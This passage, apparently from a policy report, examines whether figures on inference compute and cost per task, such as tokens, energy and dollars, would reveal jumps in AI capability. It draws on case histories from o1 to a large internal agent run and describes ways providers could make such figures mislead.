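| FLOP | Arithmetic, whatever the chip or the load | Moving data through memory, idle machines |
| Energy | The physical effort of the hardware | How much of a change comes from the model and how much from chips or batching |
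| Chip-seconds | How long the work occupies scarce equipment | Differences between chips |
| Dollars | All purchased resources, including tools, in one unit | How much is profit, discount or real cost |
| Elapsed time | How long the user waits | Parallel work: a hundred agents running for an hour take one hour |

Tokens are the easiest to collect, but they don't have a standard length because each family of models has its own tokeniser, the program that splits text into tokens. In *How Long Is a Piece of String?* (2026), the word "antidisestablishmentarianism" takes between four and nine tokens. The differences are larger outside English. In *Tokenizer Fertility and Zero-Shot Performance of Foundation Models on Ukrainian Legal Text* (2026), a 1,000-word Ukrainian court decision takes about 2,434 tokens for Llama 4 Maverick and 3,902 for Qwen 3. *The Indic Token Tax in 2026* (2026) finds that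 the tokeniser alone can change the token cost of the same text in an Indian language by a factor of two to more than ten.

Differences between tokenisers are a fairly small problem for the work that matters most here. *Token-as-a-Utility* compares several tokenisers on identical text and finds that token counts vary by a factor of 5.22 to 5.52 for Tamil and Khmer, but only 1.22 for English and at most 1.21 for programming languages. A new tokeniser therefore can't explain a tenfold rise in tokens per software task, though it could explain a severalfold rise in a Tamil-language service.

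Token counts are also only a rough guide to energy use. *Measuring the Inference Energy Efficiency of Open-Weight LLMs* (Yang and Armour, 2026) tested 86 open models on seven benchmarks and measured the energy the chips used. Ranking the models by tokens generated put 18 to 24 percent of pairs in the wrong order for energy use. In one pair that generated almost the same number of tokens, one model used 23 times as much energy as the other. Active parameter counts predicted energy use even less well. Changing the hardware multiplied energy use by between 0.5 and 2.2 but left the ranking of models almost unchanged, so a regulator could largely correct for differences between chips if it knew which ones a provider used.

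Energy per token has a different flaw, which *Characterization of Request and Token Energy Costs for LLM Inference Workloads* (2026) explains with a simple model:

energy per request = fixed energy + steps × energy per step

Suppose a request uses a fixed 100 joules plus 1 joule for each token generated. A 100-token answer then uses 200 joules and a 1,000-token answer uses 1,100. Energy per token falls from 2 joules to 1.1, while energy per request rises more than fivefold. On a heavily loaded server, energy per token can rise instead, because fewer long requests fit on a chip at once. A per-token figure could therefore rise or fall when a model starts reasoning for longer.

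Estimates of how much energy reasoning uses also depend on the comparison, so three different results can all be right. Only Yang and Armour isolated the effect of reasoning. They switched it on and off in the same models, on the same tasks, and found that it multiplied energy use by about 3.7. Chung and colleagues compared reasoning on hard problems with ordinary chat and found that it used 25 times as much energy per response. Fortune (2025) reported a factor of 30 from the AI Energy Score project, which compared reasoning models with models that lacked the ability or had it switched off. The project also runs one request at a time, unlike a commercial service.

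### When the cheaper model costs more

In *The Price Reversal Phenomenon*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested whether listed prices predict what customers pay. They ran eight models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash, on nine sets of tasks, such as competition mathematics, programming and factual questions. For each pair of models, they added each model's input and output prices per million tokens to see which looked cheaper, then compared the total bills.

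In the March 2026 version of *The Price Reversal Phenomenon*, Chen and colleagues found that the model with the lower listed price cost more in 55 of 252 comparisons, or 21.8 percent. Their May revision covers 12 sets of tasks, including work by agents, and the share rose to 32 percent of 336 comparisons.

In the largest reversal, Gemini 3 Flash cost 28 times as much as Claude Haiku 4.5 on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge ($219 against $8), even though its listed price was lower. That comparison is a little unfair, because Haiku ran without extended reasoning. But Gemini also cost 6.2 times as much as GPT-5.2 on the same test, even though Gemini's listed price was 78 percent lower. Both models used reasoning in that comparison.

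Thinking tokens (also called reasoning tokens) explain most of the reversals. On one AIME problem that both models solved, GPT-5.2 generated 1,023 tokens and Gemini 3 Flash generated 12,335. At $14 and $3 per million output tokens, GPT-5.2's answer cost about 1.4 cents and Gemini's about 3.7 cents. When Chen and colleagues recalculated the costs without charging for thinking tokens, the average number of reversals per task set fell from 6.1 to 1.8, out of a possible 28. Their revised version uses Shapley values to divide the cost differences among their causes, and in that analysis the number of turns also matters. One model may take ten times as many turns as another on the same job. *The Price of Thinking* (Moon, 2026) summarises the revised finding by saying that thinking tokens drive the reversals on single-turn tasks, while the number of turns and the growing context also contribute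 in agent work.

Chen and colleagues also ran three of the models six times on each AIME problem. On average, the longest run of a problem used 2.6 times as many thinking tokens as the shortest. The largest ratio was 9.7, with GPT-5 Mini. Prompt length was almost useless for predicting the cost of a query. A regulator could therefore conclude very little from one expensive answer.

The 32 percent figure is specific to the study's settings. GPT-5.2 ran at high effort and GPT-5 Mini at medium, while several other models offered no choice of effort level. Different settings would have produced different reversals. The March tests also didn't use caching, which can greatly reduce the bill for agents. The main finding, that price per token is a poor guide to the cost of a task, holds up better than the exact percentage.

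The cost of an output may vary even when the effort setting stays the same. Moon sent 30 AIME problems to Claude Sonnet 5, five times each, with effort explicitly set to high, and again with no setting. Anthropic's documentation lists high as the default, so the two should have been equivalent. The average cost per call was 8.0 cents with the explicit setting and 7.0 cents with the default, and the 95 percent interval for the difference was 0.2 to 2.0 cents. Moon detected no difference in accuracy.

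### Energy per prompt

A few companies have published figures for a typical prompt, and these show how much the result depends on what is counted. *Measuring the environmental impact of delivering AI at Google Scale* (Elsworth, Huang and colleagues, 2025) gives the most detailed figures. It reports that the median text prompt to Google's Gemini app used 0.24 watt-hours in May 2025, based on power measured across the machines that serve the app.

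| Part of the system | Watt-hours per prompt |
|---|---|
| AI chips in use | 0.14 |
| Ordinary processors and memory in the same machines | 0.06 |
| Machines kept idle for busy periods and failures | 0.02 |
| Cooling, power conversion and other overhead | 0.02 |
| Total | 0.24 |

Elsworth and colleagues also calculated energy per prompt as many benchmarks do, counting only the AI chips in use and only the most efficient tenth of data centres. This gave 0.10 watt-hours, less than half their other figure for the same product in the same month. Results from different research groups can differ even more. For the open model Llama 3.1 70B, two sets of measurements imply about 0.3 and 1.7 watt-hours per prompt.

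Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in June 2025 that an average ChatGPT prompt uses 0.34 watt-hours, but he did not explain what the figure included. Microsoft's estimate in *Energy use of AI inference, efficiency pathways, and test-time scaling* is 0.31 watt-hours for a median query to a large model. These figures and Google's are similar but hard to compare, because Altman's is an average, the other two are medians, and only Google fully described what it measured.

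The French company Mistral published carbon and water figures but gave no energy figure per response. It reported 1.14 grams of carbon dioxide equivalent and 45 millilitres of water for a 400-token answer from its Large 2 model, compared with Google's 0.03 grams and 0.26 millilitres for a median prompt. Mistral carried out a life-cycle assessment, while Google counted only the water that its data centres use directly, so the 170-fold gap in water does not necessarily mean an equal gap in computing. Mukherjee (2026), in *Today I learned a single Google Gemini query uses about five drops*, reports that researchers get a far higher figure when they include water used by power plants. Carbon is also a poor measure of computing because Google subtracts the clean energy it buys, which cuts the emissions it counts from electricity by nearly three quarters without changing how much work its chips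 do.

Newer estimates add their own assumptions. Sustainable AI Group's *CLEER Dashboard* (September 2026 version) estimates energy for closed models by matching them to similar open ones. By default, it multiplies the energy used by the computers by 1.45 to account for the rest of the data centre. Google reports a ratio of 1.09 for its own sites, so the default makes every estimate a third higher than Google's figure would. The dashboard also uses the same number of tokens for each model, which helps in comparing efficiency but removes the effect of one model reasoning for longer than another.

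### Medians and means

Elsworth and colleagues chose the median because a small share of prompts uses a disproportionate amount of energy. Some of these prompts involve many tokens, and others go to models with few users, whose machines run well below capacity. The median makes sense for describing a typical user, but it leaves out most of the evidence of heavy use. If 5 percent of prompts start to use 100 times as much energy, the mean rises about sixfold and the median hardly changes.

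Google's median is also based on averages for each model rather than the energy used by individual prompts. Elsworth and colleagues calculated each model's average energy per prompt, ranked the models by that average, and reported the figure for the model that served the middle prompt. Suppose 60 percent of prompts go to a small model that averages 0.2 watt-hours and 40 percent go to a large one that averages 2. The published figure would be 0.2 watt-hours, while the mean across all prompts would be 0.92. If the large model's average rose to 20 watt-hours, the published figure would still be 0.2.

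Google's median fell by a factor of 33 in the year to May 2025. Elsworth and colleagues attribute most of the drop to better models and smaller amounts to improvements such as fuller use of machines. AI systems became considerably more capable over the same period, yet anyone using this figure as a warning signal would have seen it fall sharply.

The mean responds to heavy use but is much less stable than the median. In Moon's tests, Claude Fable 5 had a median cost of 10.5 cents over 30 AIME problems and a mean of 21.6 cents. The most expensive problem cost $1.99, nearly a third of the total. Publishing the median, the mean and a high percentile would show whether a rise came from all requests or from a few very large ones.

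### What averaging can fix

Averaging removes most random variation. Chen and colleagues found that the cost of repeated runs of one problem typically varied by about 29 percent around its mean. Averaging over 60 problems of similar cost reduces the uncertainty in the mean cost to about 4 percent (29/√60). If a few problems account for most of the spending, as in Moon's test, the provider has to run those several times. Hourly changes in load also tend to average out over a day or a month.

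Measuring the whole service avoids the need to divide a batch's energy among its requests. Google, for example, divided the total energy its machines used by the number of prompts. But a provider that reports chat and agents separately has to divide the shared cost between them. Dividing it by token count tends to assign too much to long requests, and agents often have long histories. A larger sample doesn't remove these errors because they are all in the same direction.

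Even an average depends on what is counted. Providers would need common rules for counting idle machines, tools and cached text, and for dividing shared energy between products, but these rules don't exist yet. The G7's *Overview of voluntary industry-led, academic, or multistakeholder initiatives* (2026) lists 13 standards, tools and company reports, with units that include watt-hours, grams of carbon dioxide and litres of water. One of them, IEEE P7100, from an international engineering association, includes FLOP per job as an indicator and has methods for separating AI work from other computing on shared machines. FLOP per job is close to compute per task, though the purpose of IEEE P7100 is environmental.

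A common rule can be imperfect and still be useful for spotting trends. If it overstates every quarter's cost by 30 percent, the percentage change from one quarter to the next is still correct. Changing the rule distorts trends more. A company that switched from Google's narrow boundary to its full one would report a 2.4-fold jump in energy per prompt, even with the same models doing the same work.

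## Would the figures reveal a shift to heavy reasoning or agent loops?

Even perfectly measured costs would reveal only some kinds of capability jump. A shift to long reasoning or to agents can multiply the cost of a task by 20 or 100, which is hard to miss. But a better model may do more for the same money, and when tokens get cheaper, heavy reasoning can cost little more than a plain answer used to. Spending per task rose steeply with the best-known jumps of 2024, but not with several of those in 2026.

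### What each kind of jump does to the cost

The table applies the cost identity to an invented task. In the baseline, the model makes one call of 2,000 tokens at $10 per million tokens.

| Change | Cost per million tokens | Tokens per call | Calls | Cost per call | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | $10 | 2,000 | 1 | $0.02 | $0.02 |
| Heavy reasoning | $10 | 40,000 | 1 | $0.40 | $0.40 |
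| Agent loop | $10 | 4,000 | 50 | $0.04 | $2.00 |
| Better model, same tokens | $10 | 2,000 | 1 | $0.02 | $0.02 |
| Heavy reasoning, tokens ten times cheaper | $1 | 40,000 | 1 | $0.04 | $0.04 |
| Agent loop, tokens ten times cheaper | $1 | 4,000 | 50 | $0.004 | $0.20 |

Heavy reasoning raises the cost per task 20-fold and the agent loop raises it 100-fold, but the agent loop just doubles the cost per call. A regulator who saw only the cost per call couldn't tell the agent loop from heavy reasoning with cheap tokens, because both cost 4 cents per call. With both agent loops and cheap tokens, customers use 100 times as many tokens per task as at the baseline, yet the cost per call falls to a fifth of the baseline.

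A provider can make its tokens ten times cheaper overnight by sending requests to a much smaller model. If tokens of a given capability get 1.7 times cheaper each year, as Zhu estimated, the same drop would take a little over four years.

The better model is harder to detect, because its row matches the baseline in every column and only its success rate would reveal the improvement. Opposite changes can also cancel. If a new model needs half as many tokens per call and customers let it run for twice as many calls, the agent loop still costs $2.00.

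The three parts of the identity, together with the success rate on a fixed task set, are enough to tell all six rows apart.

### When only the traffic changes

The average compute or cost per request in real use can rise even when no model has changed. Suppose an ordinary request uses 1 unit of compute and a heavy one uses 100. If heavy requests grow from 1 to 5 percent of traffic, the mean roughly triples, from 1.99 units to 5.95, though each kind of request uses the same compute as before.

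| Share of heavy requests | Mean | Median | 98th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.99 | 1 | 1 |
| 5% | 5.95 | 1 | 100 |
| 20% | 20.8 | 1 | 100 |
| 60% | 60.4 | 100 | 100 |

The median doesn't move until heavy requests make up half of all traffic, and then it jumps a hundredfold. The 98th percentile jumps early, then doesn't change as heavy use keeps growing. The mean rises throughout, but it doesn't show whether heavy requests have become more common or heavier. If heavy requests stayed at 1 percent of traffic and their cost rose to 500 units, the mean would be 5.99, almost the same as before.

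The mean is also unsteady. Mytton's *The environmental impact of Google Gemini AI text prompts* quotes Elsworth and colleagues as saying that the extreme values in Google's energy data varied significantly over time.

A provider could avoid this choice by publishing the whole distribution, as the share of requests in each cost band, with each band covering, say, a threefold range. If heavy requests became more common, the band around 100 units might grow from 1 to 5 percent of requests. Requests would instead move from that band to one around 500 if the heavy ones became heavier.

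Real traffic has already changed in this way. *State of AI* (Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues, 2025) analysed records of more than 100 trillion tokens from OpenRouter, a service that passes developers' requests on to hundreds of models. By late 2025, the average prompt had grown from about 1,500 tokens to more than 6,000, and the average completion, which includes hidden reasoning, from about 150 tokens to 400. Someone who saw only these averages might have concluded that models were now doing much more work on every request.

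Much of the growth came from programming, whose share of tokens rose from about 11 percent to over 50 percent during 2025. Programming prompts often exceeded 20,000 tokens, while prompts for other kinds of work stayed short.

This would have been only partly a false alarm. The averages rose largely because people brought different work, but they probably did so because models had become good enough at programming to be worth the money. A regulator would want to know about that too. The breakdown by type of work makes the rise understandable, and producing it needn't intrude much on customers' privacy. OpenRouter categorizes only about 0.25 percent of prompts, all from customers who have agreed to it, and uses at most the first 1,000 characters of each.

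OpenRouter records every request separately, so Aubakirova and colleagues couldn't count how many requests belonged to one task. They found that a rising share of tokens came from requests that ended with the model calling a tool. Any provider could count such requests without knowing where a task begins and ends, so the count is a rough substitute for calls per task.

### What a fixed task set adds

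A fixed task set removes the effect of changing traffic. *FrontierPhysics* (You, Ke and colleagues, 2026) is the closest existing example of the kind of report a regulator would need. It has 56 tasks, built from physicists' own research projects, in which an agent has to review the literature, do the research and write a paper. The researchers ran 22 models three times on each task, some at more than one effort level, and published the mean, median and 95th percentile of the cost per run, along with the number of calls.

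Their data include three generations of OpenAI's Sol model, each at its highest effort setting.

| Model | Runs that passed | Mean cost per run | Mean output tokens per run | Mean model calls | Mean tool calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.1% | $10.35 | 90,000 | 154 | 117 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 14.3% | $6.38 | 110,000 | 194 | 179 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 19.6% | $5.33 | 210,000 | 158 | 281 |

The pass rate nearly tripled while the cost of a run fell steadily, by half overall. (Each pass rate comes from 168 runs and has a margin of error of four to six points.) Output tokens per task more than doubled, but lower prices or better caching more than offset the increase, so the cost figures alone would not have revealed it.

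GPT-6.1 Sol made 2.4 times as many tool calls as GPT-5.6 Sol but almost the same number of calls to the model, because it often used several tools at once. If a rule required companies to report "calls per task" without defining a call, one company could report 158 and another 281 for identical work.

The same tests show that a mean can hide large differences in cost between runs. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra at maximum effort both cost about $26.90 per run on average. Opus had a median of $24.86 and a 95th percentile of $51.89, while Astra had a median of $15.24 and a 95th percentile of $90.77. Most Opus runs cost similar amounts, while most Astra runs were cheap and a few were very expensive. If regulators mainly want to know which tasks require enormous effort, Astra's distribution is more informative.

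Success rates also have weaknesses. The reference answers may be wrong, which matters most for the strongest models. In *TheoPhysEval*, Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) at first marked several of GPT-6 Astra's correct answers to unpublished theoretical physics problems as errors because the experts' solutions contained subtle mistakes. In the *FrontierPhysics* tests, a manual review found that graders had wrongly failed nine of 168 Astra runs. Correcting only these would raise the pass rate by about five points.

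A spending cap can also make average spending a poor measure of progress. *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) gave five models one attempt each at 68 mathematical conjectures, with a limit of $300 per attempt. GPT-6 Astra resolved two and the others resolved none. Its other 66 attempts all reached the limit, so its average spending would have been nearly the same if it had solved nothing, and only the success count showed its progress.

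The cap was hard to apply because OpenAI hadn't yet published a price for Astra, so the testers used GPT-5.6 Sol's prices instead. At Astra's actual prices, one further conjecture that it disproved had cost $405, so they didn't count it in the main result. Dollar figures, unlike token counts, depend on a price, so they are least reliable before a model goes on sale, when a warning would be most useful.

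A fixed set also doesn't measure performance at budgets nobody tried. Brown, in *Implications of Large-Scale Test-Time Compute*, argues for publishing whole curves of performance against compute instead of single scores. But even a long curve won't extend to the compute a company would use if it ran thousands of agents on one problem.

### From o1 to Gemini 3 Deep Think

OpenAI released a preview of o1 on September 12, 2024. The model wrote long hidden reasoning before each answer, so token counts broken down by model would have revealed the shift to heavy reasoning that day. An average over all traffic would have revealed it months later. On OpenRouter, reasoning models still handled a negligible share of tokens in early 2025 and passed half only late in the year.

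The o3 preview of December 2024 is the clearest case of a jump that came with heavy spending. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* reports that the cheaper of two configurations scored 75.7 percent, while the other scored about 88 percent using roughly 172 times as much compute. In response, ARC Prize required every reported result to include its cost. OpenAI had also trained this version of o3 on 75 percent of the public training puzzles, so compute was not the whole explanation.

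The dollar figures for o3 were much less stable than the compute ratio. *OpenAI o3 breakthrough high score on ARC-AGI-PUB* (Willison, 2024) noted on the day of the announcement that the cheaper configuration cost $6,677 for 400 public puzzles, or about $17 each. Multiplying by the compute ratio of 172 gives about $2,900 a puzzle for the expensive configuration, close to the first estimate of $3,000. *OpenAI’s o3 costs way, way more than you think* (Gülen, 2025) reported that the estimate for the expensive configuration had risen to about $30,000 by April 2025. *Addendum to ARC-AGI analysis (18 Nov ’25)* (2025) puts the cheaper configuration at $200 a puzzle, which would make the expensive one about $34,000 at the same ratio.

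The tested system had done the same puzzles with the same compute, and only the assumed price per token had changed. A regulator tracking dollar costs would have seen a false tenfold jump in April 2025. ARC Prize has since recalculated the costs again, using the price of a related model, o3-pro.

Product figures would not have included the o3 preview, because customers couldn't use it yet. It would have shown up in December only if its developer had chosen to include unreleased models in results on a test set.

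In November 2025 Google announced Gemini 3 Pro and Deep Think, a mode that reasons more heavily. On the first set of ARC-AGI puzzles, Pro scored 75 percent at 49 cents a puzzle, while Deep Think scored 87.5 percent. *Addendum to ARC-AGI analysis (18 Nov ’25)* gives a presumed cost for Deep Think of $44.26 a puzzle, about 90 times Pro's. Cost per task would have distinguished Deep Think immediately if Google had reported it, but outsiders had only an estimate. That estimate was probably among the provisional figures, based on Gemini 3 Pro's prices, mentioned in the notes to ARC Prize's leaderboard.

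Gemini 3 Pro was also a large advance, but its costs did not reveal it. On the harder ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, it scored 31.1 percent at $0.81 per puzzle, while GPT-5.1, the next best model, scored 17.6 percent at $1.17, according to The Algorithmic Bridge's *Google Gemini 3 Is the Best Model Ever*. A threshold for high spending would have flagged Deep Think but missed Pro, though Google announced them together.

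### Better results for the same money

Google's next version, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 77.1 percent on ARC-AGI-2, up from 31.1 percent, while its cost per task rose from 81 to 96 cents. Its score was also well above the 45.1 percent that Deep Think had reached with heavy reasoning. *Gemini Takes the Lead* attributes the gain mostly to a better model, because Gemini 3.1 Pro used about as many tokens as its predecessor on a separate group of benchmarks. The 19 percent rise in cost is smaller than many of the errors in measuring cost per output, so nobody would have treated it as a warning of a jump in capability.

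OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.5* (2026) reports that GPT-5.5, released in April 2026, scored higher than GPT-5.4 and used fewer tokens on each of three programming tests.

| Test | GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 (command-line work) | 75.1% | 82.7% |
| Expert-SWE (programming tasks that take people a median of 20 hours) | 68.5% | 73.1% |
| SWE-Bench Pro (fixing real software) | 57.7% | 58.6% |

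OpenAI chose the tests, and the last gain is tiny. Still, the company described the model's cybersecurity abilities as a step up from GPT-5.4's and applied stricter safeguards to them. A regulator would most want to hear about this sort of change, but would have inferred the opposite from a falling token count.

Dollar figures would have been no clearer. OpenAI charged more per token for GPT-5.5 than for GPT-5.4, but if the price per token rises by half and the number of tokens falls by a third, the cost of a task stays the same. The company also sped up token generation by more than 20 percent through better load balancing, which would lower its own cost per token without making the model more capable.

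GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, went further in the same direction. Chandra and colleagues tested it and four other agents on 50 physics problems, most of which would take a leading specialist up to about a day. Each agent could search the web and run programs, and attempted every problem once with no token limit.

| Agent's model | Problems solved | Tokens used | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
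| GPT-6 Astra | 49 | 37 million | $116 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 46 | 211 million | $240 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 34 | 607 million | $95 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 27 | 1,026 million | $37 |
| GLM 5.3 | 21 | 972 million | $312 |

Astra, the best agent, used the fewest tokens. DeepSeek's model used 27 times as many and solved little more than half as many problems, so anyone who took higher token use per task as a sign of greater capability would have ranked these systems almost exactly backwards. Astra cost an average of $2.33 per problem, about a quarter of one percent of the $960 that a software engineer's eight-hour day costs at METR's assumed rate of $120 an hour. Any threshold for suspicious spending would be higher than that, so it would not flag Astra.

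There are no results for earlier models on these problems, so the table can't show how large the jump was. ARC Prize has earlier results for ARC-AGI-3, its test with unfamiliar games, and called Astra "a noticeable step-function change in frontier model capabilities". There too, the better configuration cost less. On games that Astra solved with both scaffolds, the scaffold that preserved its reasoning between requests used 49 percent fewer tokens.

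Astra was cheap to run on well-defined problems but not on the open-ended *FrontierPhysics* tasks, where it cost about twelve times as much per run and passed less than a quarter of the tasks.

### Ten thousand agents inside OpenAI

Heavy compute use returned with the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the equations of fluid flow can break down. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) gives an unusually full account of the compute behind its solution. A group of about 10,000 agents found the proof roughly 88 hours after the effort began. The agents sent 2.7 million messages and wrote about 130 billion output tokens on this problem.

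The company used about 300 billion output tokens across all the problems it attempted. Willison calculated that these would cost $15 million at GPT-6 Astra's public prices, which puts the Navier–Stokes share at $6.5 million. This fits the "millions of dollars" OpenAI executives gave in Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026), though the internal model's real cost is unknown.

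Almost none of this would stand out in figures per output. The task averaged about 48,000 tokens per message, close to the heavy-reasoning example in this section's first table. A message between agents isn't quite the same as an output, but OpenAI gave no better count. If all 10,000 agents ran for the full 88 hours, each wrote about 40 tokens a second, an ordinary speed for a chatbot. Only the task's total token count would stand out, at more than three million times that of the heavy-reasoning example.

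Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* reports that the agents ran on a model that the public couldn't use. Even perfect reporting of commercial traffic would therefore have shown nothing unusual in September.

A report on internal use could have revealed the run early. At a steady rate of spending, the run would have passed $1 million in its first 14 hours. But a monthly or quarterly report would have arrived after OpenAI's announcement, since the company started the run on September 1, had the proof on September 5 and published it on September 8.

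The figures also couldn't have shown how much of the result came from the new model and how much from the scale of the run. OpenAI used 130 billion tokens with a model it called "significantly more capable than GPT‑6 Astra". That model was still in training, and the company replaced it with an improved version partway through. Separating the two causes would require running Astra with the same number of tokens, which OpenAI doesn't report having done.

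In the same effort, nearly 100 agents worked for about 50 hours to produce a result on the Euler equations, which describe fluids without viscosity. OpenAI gave no token count, but if those agents wrote at the same rate as the others, they used about 740 million tokens, which would cost $37,000 at Astra's prices. That is less than one percent of the cost of the Navier–Stokes result, though the Euler result was also major. A threshold high enough to exclude routine research could easily have missed it.

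The mix of tasks would also complicate figures for internal use. By April 2026, more than 85 percent of OpenAI's staff used its programming agent, Codex, every week, in departments from finance to communications. An average over all employee use would combine thousands of routine jobs with a few huge research runs. Figures for the largest single tasks would be far more informative than the average, especially if the company also stated which model each task used.

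### Hits, misses and false alarms

The table sums up what cost or token figures would have revealed without any test scores beside them.

| Episode | Change in cost or tokens per task | Would the figures have given a warning? |
|---|---|---|
| o1, September 2024 | Long hidden reasoning added to each answer | Yes, in figures for that model |
| o3 preview, December 2024 | 172 times more compute in its larger configuration | Yes, on a test set, but not in product figures |
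| Gemini 3 Deep Think, November 2025 | About 90 times the cost of Gemini 3 Pro | Yes, using an estimated cost |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Cost up 19 percent | No |
| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | Fewer tokens | No |
| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | Fewest tokens of five agents in physics | No |
| Navier–Stokes proof, September 2026 | About 130 billion output tokens | Only in figures for internal use |

That makes three hits, three misses and one case that depends entirely on whether the report covers internal work. There was also one clear false alarm, when the estimated cost of o3 rose tenfold with no change in the system, and a partial one, when OpenRouter usage shifted towards programming.

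This reconstruction is generous. No provider published such figures at the time, so the evidence comes from outside testers and companies' own announcements. The episodes are famous and were chosen after their outcomes were known. Nobody has checked the months between them to count how often spending rose without a jump in capability, so the rate of false alarms is unknown.

The order of the hits and misses probably matters more than the totals. The hits date from when developers were introducing long reasoning, and a model that reasoned at length stood out from others that didn't. Now that most leading models reason, a better one may need less reasoning, so a warning system designed around o3 would have been out of date within about a year.

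Adding success rates on fixed tasks would make it possible to detect all three jumps that the figures missed, but the detection would come from the scores, and cost would only help to explain the jumps. The Navier–Stokes run is the exception, because no benchmark contained that problem and the heavy compute use came before the answer. Even there, heavy compute use was an unreliable guide to success. OpenAI used about 170 billion output tokens on the other problems it attempted, more than on Navier–Stokes, and its announcement reports only the Euler result from them.

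## How could a provider make the figures mislead, and could anyone check?

Providers can make compute and cost figures misleadingly high or low, often without reporting a false number. A company that bills by the token gains from overcounting tokens, but a rule that brings scrutiny when compute per output rises would give it a reason to undercount them. Researchers have developed several ways to check token counts, though most look for overcharging. Under-reporting would be the greater worry for someone watching for capability jumps, and it is harder to catch because the auditor has to establish that no other computing took place.

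### Incentives in both directions

Customers who pay by the token usually have to trust the provider's count. *Is Your LLM Overcharging You?* (Velasco, Tsirtsis and colleagues, 2025) points out that a model can divide the same text into tokens in several ways. If the model writes "Damascus" as two tokens, the provider could report four and double the charge, and the customer would receive the same word.

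On one small open model, Velasco and colleagues found that a provider could overcharge by up to 11.2 percent while claiming only divisions of the text into tokens that the model might plausibly have produced. Under stricter settings, which rule out more of the unlikely divisions, the maximum overcharge fell to 1.8 or 0.28 percent. They propose charging by the character instead, because the number of characters stays the same however the provider divides the text. This wouldn't help with hidden reasoning, because customers can't see the characters to count them.

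A provider can also raise the bill by making the model do more work than the task is worth. *Test-Time Compute Games* (Velasco, Rontogiannis and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of a model that is right 70 percent of the time with light reasoning, which costs the provider 25 cents, and 90 percent of the time with heavy reasoning, which costs $1. The provider charges 25 percent above cost, and each percentage point of accuracy is worth 2 cents to the user. Together, the provider and user gain $1.15 from light reasoning and only 80 cents from heavy reasoning. But the provider earns 25 cents from heavy reasoning instead of 6, and it keeps the customer as long as rivals' offers are worth even less to them.

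In experiments with open models, this kind of market was up to 19 percent inefficient by a standard economic measure. A regulator would see a real rise in compute per output, even though the models had gained little new ability.

A reporting rule can create the opposite incentive. If a company must do extra testing once it averages 100,000 tokens per output, and it averages 110,000, it has a reason to look for a definition that lowers the figure to 90,000.

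The two incentives partly offset each other if the law requires a provider to use the same token count for its bills and its reports. A provider that left tokens out of its reports would then have to give them to customers free, and one that padded its bills would attract the regulator's attention. But this works only when customers pay by the token, which excludes flat-fee subscriptions and a developer's use of a model for its own research.

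### Choosing what counts as an output

People can disagree in good faith about how to measure an output, but a provider can also pick the measure that suits it. Suppose a customer asks an agent to fix a bug. The provider runs four attempts in parallel, each with 50 calls of 4,000 tokens. Another model then uses 20,000 tokens to choose the best attempt, and the customer receives the fix with a 500-token summary.

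| What the provider counts | Tokens per output |
|---|---|
| The visible summary | 500 |
| An average call | 4,000 |
| The winning attempt | 200,000 |
| All four attempts and the choice between them | 820,000 |

Every figure in the table is true, and the largest is 1,640 times the smallest.

*Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (Casper, Bailey and Schreier, 2025) proposes seven principles for counting the cost of developing a model, several of which also suit the cost of running one. The main rule is to count everything the project uses, including discarded versions and work that turned out to be unnecessary. Under this rule, the count for the bug fix is 820,000 tokens. The paper criticises guidelines from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, for leaving out discarded branches and repeated computation, because developers could use these exclusions to hide much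 of their work.

A provider can also lower its average tokens per output by counting more outputs. Suppose a chat product answers a request in 10,000 tokens, then writes a title and three suggested follow-up questions at 50 tokens each. Counting all five as outputs lowers the average from 10,000 tokens to 2,040. To prevent this, a rule could require providers to divide total tokens by the number of user requests.

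Casper and colleagues would let developers leave out work that only reduces risks to society, so that the accounting doesn't discourage safety measures. For inference, this might cover a small model that screens each answer for dangerous content. But a developer could relabel ordinary checking of its answers as safety work. Casper and colleagues would therefore require developers to justify every exemption and estimate in an itemised report open to auditors.

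### Splitting jobs and averaging users

If a threshold applies to each job separately, companies have an incentive to split jobs to stay under it. For example, if a rule covers jobs above 1 million tokens, a company can split a research job of 3 million into four jobs of 750,000, each starting from the previous one's notes. Casper and colleagues close a similar loophole for training by treating companies in a formal partnership as one developer. For inference, a provider could label every call with the job that started it and add up related jobs over a month.

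A customer can also spread its computing across several cloud providers or countries, so no single provider's records show the total (Ansari, 2026, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*).

The number of calls can also be too high. *Invisible Tokens, Visible Bills* (2025), a position paper on hidden charges, distinguishes "token inflation" in reasoning models from "call inflation" in agent services. Labelling calls by job would let an auditor look for both padding and splitting.

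Averages can hide heavy use even if nobody splits anything. Suppose 1,000 agent jobs use 1 million tokens each, and 1 million chats use 1,000 tokens each. The company then launches a free version, and chats grow tenfold while agent jobs double. The mean falls from about 2,000 tokens to about 1,200. It would be hard to prove that the company meant to mislead anyone, because it might have launched the free version for ordinary commercial reasons. Separate figures for chats and agents would show the doubling whatever the company intended.

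### Moving work out of the count

A model's token count falls when another model or tool does part of the work. For example, a provider could offer a research tool that runs a second model for 50,000 tokens and returns a page of notes to the main model, which then writes 3,000 tokens. A report that counted only the main model's tokens would leave out 94 percent of the total.

To close this gap, a rule would have to cover any model that a tool uses, including one run by another company. The provider may not know exactly how much computing the other company used. Casper and colleagues accept reasonable estimates in such cases if the developer documents them.

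Work on the customer's side is harder to include in the figures. A provider might sell a plain model and let a customer's software make 500 attempts at a problem and test the results. The provider would see only 500 ordinary requests. If the customer downloads an open model and runs it on private machines, no provider sees the work. Ansari concludes that only controls on the hardware could replace monitoring in that case.

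### Pricing below cost

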